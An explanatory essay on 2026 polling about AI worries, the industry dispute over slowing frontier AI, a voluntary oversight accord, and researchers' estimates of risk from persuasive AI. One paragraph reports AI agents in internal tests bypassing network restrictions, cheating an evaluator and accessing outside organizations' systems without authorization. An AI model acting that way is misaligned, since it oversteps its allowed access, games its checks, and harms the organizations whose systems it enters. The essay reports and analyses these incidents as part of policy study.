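Americans in both parties worry about AI, but Democrats worry more. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults, including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, said AI is developing too fast. The gap is similar in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

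Democrats and Republicans are closer on what the government should do. About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, so many people don't yet associate the issue with a party.

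The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life also rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

People in richer countries tend to worry more about AI. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 40% of people in 18 high-income countries were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% in 18 middle-income ones. Only 14% and 13%, respectively, were more excited than concerned, since many people felt both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) likewise found nearly equal excitement and nervousness, often in the same people. But Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries. These differences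 probably depend partly on the questions asked.

These polls are poor measures of concern about extinction, because people who worry about AI may be worried about jobs. In 34 of the 37 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to create them. Someone who fears unemployment and someone who fears extinction might both say that AI is moving too fast, but want different laws.

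Countries could also agree on the danger but disagree about who should manage it. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found that across 12 mostly middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. In Peru, 57% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to do this, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. A safety proposal might therefore win or lose support depending on which government made it.

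### The 2026 dispute over pace

In 2026 the leaders of rival AI companies agreed more with each other about the danger than with the American president. In July, AI company employees issued a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By then the companies had evidence from their own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts how, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had accessed real organizations' systems without authorization.

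Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) lists Amodei's three proposed steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to it. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

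Trump rejected the idea of guardrails. Axios summed up his position in the headline *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). He opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

These divisions don't match the AI systems people use. Grok was the outlier in several audits, yet its owner sided with the head of Anthropic. Trump disagrees with about half of his party's supporters about the pace of AI. Among people who use chatbots, most Democrats and most Republicans use ChatGPT, so different products can't easily explain the gap between the parties.

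The companies' interests explain more. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so each has reason to wait for the others. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the step a company can take by itself, while the two harder steps depend on competitors and governments. A company near the front might also gain if everyone slowed down together, so calling for restraint doesn't prove that someone is acting against their own interests.

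Party leaders probably matter too. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries such as China is highly important, which fits Trump's argument. But a poll can't show whether he shaped voters' views or adopted them. Researchers could test his influence by telling a random half of Republican respondents his position before asking for their own.

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, although they had disagreed about slowing AI development. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It resembles Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, since its signatories could support audits without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. It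 also shows the limits of public agreement, because most Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but the accord can't be enforced in court.

The United States and China reached a similarly limited agreement that month. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) covers their plan for talks, which the American government announced along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Governments can exchange warnings without agreeing on how likely extinction is, but they would probably need more agreement to accept costly limits on their own companies.

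This case is only a weak test of the 2023 argument. In October 2026, few Americans were using chatbots for information about the elections, and the main participants in the dispute were experts and politicians who had other sources. If the public came to depend on AI systems to understand the danger, their answers could matter much more than they did in 2026.

### How large the danger might be

Two researchers who worry about persuasive AI consider it a smaller problem than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Kokotajlo expects society's ability to form accurate beliefs to decline gradually and not massively. He gives a 5% chance that this problem is more important than alignment. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes guesses that persuasion, as a problem distinct from alignment, is "maybe 10x smaller" than the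 standard scenarios of alignment failure.

Kokotajlo's figure is how confident he is about which problem is larger, while Barnes's is how much larger one is than the other. Someone could accept both by thinking that persuasion is probably a much smaller problem but has a 5% chance of being the larger one.

Counting another way, Barnes guesses that about a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure might involve society-wide persuasion. This overlaps with her first guess, because an AI system that seeks power could use persuasion to get it.

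Kokotajlo calls the decline in public reasoning an existential risk factor, meaning that it makes an existential catastrophe more likely even if it doesn't cause one itself. If people can't agree on what AI systems are doing, they may notice a dangerous system too late or fail to pass a law that would have stopped it. Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which could be well before any AI system takes control. A decline in public reasoning could make that date come sooner.

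Some invented numbers show how to estimate the effect of a risk factor. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if public debate works well and 12% if society fragments, and the chance of fragmentation is 30%. The overall risk is then

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 12% = 10.6%.

Fragmentation adds 0.6 percentage points, although it never causes a catastrophe by itself. The result depends heavily on the difference between 10% and 12%, which nobody has measured. That difference would be close to zero if a few companies and governments made the important decisions regardless of public opinion, but it could be large if they would act only under public pressure.

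Persuasive AI could also directly cause catastrophe. The worst outcomes Barnes describes include a stable authoritarian regime, which would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever. Such a regime might suppress every rival view, so it could arise without fragmentation.

None of these figures comes from data on how often societies fail in this way. Barnes calls another set of her estimates "very made-up numbers". One of them is a 15% chance that highly persuasive AI would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning. She counts an AI as highly persuasive if about half of people would come to trust it over other sources for at least a few days, even after a warning that it might lie.

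Barnes also thinks that warnings of a decline in public reasoning have usually been wrong, so the claim needs stronger evidence than most. Both researchers wrote before ChatGPT. The experiments since then support their expectation that AI would become good at persuasion, though most of the effect faded within months.
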